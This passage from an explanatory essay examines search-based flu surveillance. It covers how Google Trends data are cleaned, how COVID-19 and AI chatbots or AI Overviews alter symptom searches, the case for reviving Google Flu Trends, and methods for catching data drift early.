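
They then smoothed out random fluctuations using only past values, since a real forecaster would not have later ones. Finally, they removed long-term trends.

To test the method, they forecast US hospital admissions for flu one week ahead. Adding raw Trends data made the forecasts worse than using past admissions alone. Adding cleaned data improved accuracy by 58% nationally and 24% at the state level. These percentages come from a ratio of mean squared errors, so they overstate the reduction in the typical error. If the national ratio was 1.58, the typical error fell by about 20%.

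Removing trends protects a forecast against slow drift, whatever the cause, but it also removes any real long-term change in how many people search because they are ill. This loss hardly matters for next week's forecast, but it makes the cleaned data useless for deciding whether this winter is worse than one five years ago. A smooth trend fitted to earlier data also would not remove a sudden jump like the one in 2022.

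### Symptom searches during COVID-19

In early 2020, someone who searched for "fever" might have had influenza, COVID-19 or neither. News coverage and illness rose together, as they had in January 2013, but this time a new disease shared many of influenza's symptoms.

Cai and Sousa-Pinto (2022), in *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*, examined the year from January 21, 2020, the day the CDC confirmed the first US case of COVID-19. They fitted a seasonal time-series model to four earlier years of Google Trends data to forecast how much people would have searched for influenza, and for a combination of cough, fever, sore throat and difficulty breathing, without the pandemic.

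Searches about influenza and searches for the shared symptoms were both above their forecasts' 95% ranges in the same six of the first 13 weeks. After that, both stayed within their ranges nationally. The correlation between actual and forecast flu searches was −0.20 over the first 13 weeks, compared with 0.90 from late July to mid-October.

Cai and Sousa-Pinto then compared the flu searches with the CDC's percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness (ILI) and with the share of news stories that mentioned flu.

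| Correlation of flu searches with | Year to January 20, 2020 | Year to January 20, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits for flu-like illness | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| News stories about flu | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The searches followed visits for influenza-like illness less closely than before, but followed the news about as closely. Cai and Sousa-Pinto concluded that media coverage may have caused the unusual searches.

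The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of news from that of illness. What the ILI count measured also changed. A patient with COVID-19, a fever and a cough counted as an ILI case if nobody had identified the virus, and people who were afraid of infection may have stayed away from clinics. A weaker match between searches and ILI visits could therefore come from changes in visits as well as changes in searching. News about flu also rises and falls with the flu season, so its correlation with searches doesn't show that it caused them.

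National news alone can't easily explain the differences between states. Searches for the shared symptoms were outside the forecast range in four weeks in California and 21 in Texas. Local outbreaks or local news could account for this, although the forecasts may have been worse for some states. A stronger study would have estimated the effects of news and illness in the same model, as Liang and Scammon did for earlier flu seasons, and used laboratory tests to tell the two diseases apart.

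### Chatbots and answers on the search page

People can now ask a chatbot about their symptoms instead of searching, or read an AI-written answer above Google's results. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) measured how people's searching changed when they started using ChatGPT. They used browsing records from US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025 to compare 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly with households that did so later.

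Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for about four weeks after a household started using ChatGPT. They then declined, and were down by about 39% of their previous average 20 to 30 weeks after the household started. Households chose when to start, perhaps when they were looking for a job or beginning a project, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the decline.

A second comparison avoids part of this problem because OpenAI chose when access changed. On February 5, 2025, it gave people without an account access to ChatGPT's web search. Shi and colleagues found no detectable overall change in conventional searches among existing users who gained access. But among households that had searched relatively little before, weekly searches fell by 3.7, or 36%.

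This looks more like behavioral drift than population drift, because the share of households that used Google each month stayed near 49% throughout the study. The web analytics company Similarweb also estimates that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*).

The effect on a flu estimate depends on which searches disappear. If people make 39% fewer searches of every kind, the query fraction stays the same. If they take a fifth of their flu questions to a chatbot but otherwise search as before, the fraction falls by about a fifth, and so does the estimate from a model like GFT with a slope of 1.

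Answers on the results page could instead increase searches. The technology site Gadget Hacks describes an experiment in which Google compared users who saw its AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, with users who didn't. Usage was more than 10% higher among those who saw them, for the types of queries that produced an overview. If this applied to flu searches and few others, the query fraction would rise by about 10%, and a model with a slope of 1 would raise an estimate of 4% to 4.4%.

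None of this research measured health searches separately. Shi and colleagues had no record of what people typed into ChatGPT. The size and direction of these changes' effect on search-based flu estimates in 2025 and 2026 are therefore unknown.

Google Trends may not show the change clearly either. By April 2026, Google's FAQ said that Trends excludes the internal searches made by AI Overviews and by AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, but it didn't say whether Trends counts the questions people type into AI Mode. In *We Need Google Trends for AI*, Marsh (2026) wants companies to publish similar data on what people ask AI tools. He wants to use the data to judge the tools' risks to society, but health researchers could also use it to see which questions have moved from search engines to AI tools.

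### Whether to bring GFT back

The essay *Bring back Google Flu Trends*, written after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that public health gave up on a useful method too early. It says that GFT was usually not far off and that later researchers found ways to correct it. It also repeats Kandula and Shaman's objection to judging search estimates only against the CDC's final figures.

The essay's proposal is more cautious than its title suggests. It recommends adjusting the estimates continuously and combining searches with other sources, such as social media, hospital records and reports from volunteers. If one source fails, the others can keep the combined estimate accurate. The essay also argues that such a system would probably not take money from local health budgets, because companies already collect most of the data for other purposes.

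Combining sources offers less protection when the same event distorts all of them. In the New York study by Nagar and colleagues, searches and tweets showing awareness of flu jumped together after Boston's emergency declaration. A system that used both would have counted the same rise in concern twice. The essay acknowledges that COVID-19 changed how people search for infectious diseases and made reliable systems harder to build.

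A revived service might be better at showing when a season starts than how severe it is. In *External validity of Google search queries for seasonal and cross-annual trends*, Kohring, Akmatov and colleagues compared German searches with new cases of Lyme disease and hay fever. They concluded that Google Trends could help detect changes in when the season begins, but was not valid enough to estimate trends from year to year. Neither disease spreads from person to person as flu does, so the result may not apply directly to flu, but GFT had the same trouble estimating levels across years.

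Access to data is another obstacle. The essay attributes part of GFT's bad reputation to secrecy, since Google could not answer its critics properly without releasing data. A new service run by outsiders would depend on a company that can change its sampling at any time. Outsiders also lost Google Correlate when Google closed it in December 2019. Djorno and colleagues had to start from flu terms that others had found with it in 2009 and 2010, then add related queries from Trends.

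Search data could still provide flu estimates about a week before official figures. US hospitals have had to report flu admissions since February 2022, and the weekly figures come out after a one-week delay. A service that combined those figures with current searches could be useful, but one that used searches alone would have GFT's original weakness, with less stable data.

### Detecting drift early

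The most useful check is a parallel criterion, meaning an independent measure that arrives soon after each estimate. For GFT, the CDC's weekly percentage was such a measure. Checking the direction of GFT's errors against it would have revealed the drift sooner than checking their average size. GFT was too high in all but eight of 108 weeks, so there must have been at least one unbroken run of 12 high weeks. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance that a given set of 12 weeks would all be too high would be about 1 in 4,000. GFT's errors were not independent, which makes such a run less surprising, but it would still have been a good reason to investigate.

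When searches and doctor visits diverge, comparing them can't show which one has drifted from the actual level of illness. Both were changing in spring 2020. Laboratory tests or regular surveys of whether people are ill can help show which measure has drifted.

Fixed test queries can detect some changes within a day, without any health data. An analyst chooses a set of terms and a past period, and downloads the same data every week. Since the past can't change, any shift larger than the usual sampling error must come from the data collection. Myburgh's comparison worked this way, and a routine version would also have detected the extra zeros in 2024. The terms should include rare ones, because they usually turn into zeros first.

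This test would miss a new feature that leads people to search for flu more often, because those searches are real and Google would count them correctly. To detect such features, researchers could enter the same flu queries every week and save the results page, including the suggestions and any AI-written answer. The saved pages would show when something changed, but not how many people responded to it. Only Google can measure that, by withholding the feature from a random group of users.

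A public log of platform changes would make these checks easier to interpret. Google's chart notes give dates but no details, and Google told Health Trends users about the 2022 change by email. A useful log entry would give the date, the kinds of searches affected and whether Google had revised older data. Publishing the old and new versions of the data together for several months would let researchers work out how to convert one into the other.

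Researchers should test a model again every season, using its estimates as first published. An archive of those estimates makes this possible, and would have kept Google's 2009 revision from hiding GFT's failure to detect a wave of flu. The tests should measure errors in level and timing as well as correlation, and should cover spring and summer, because accuracy in ordinary winters does not show that a model can track flu at other times.
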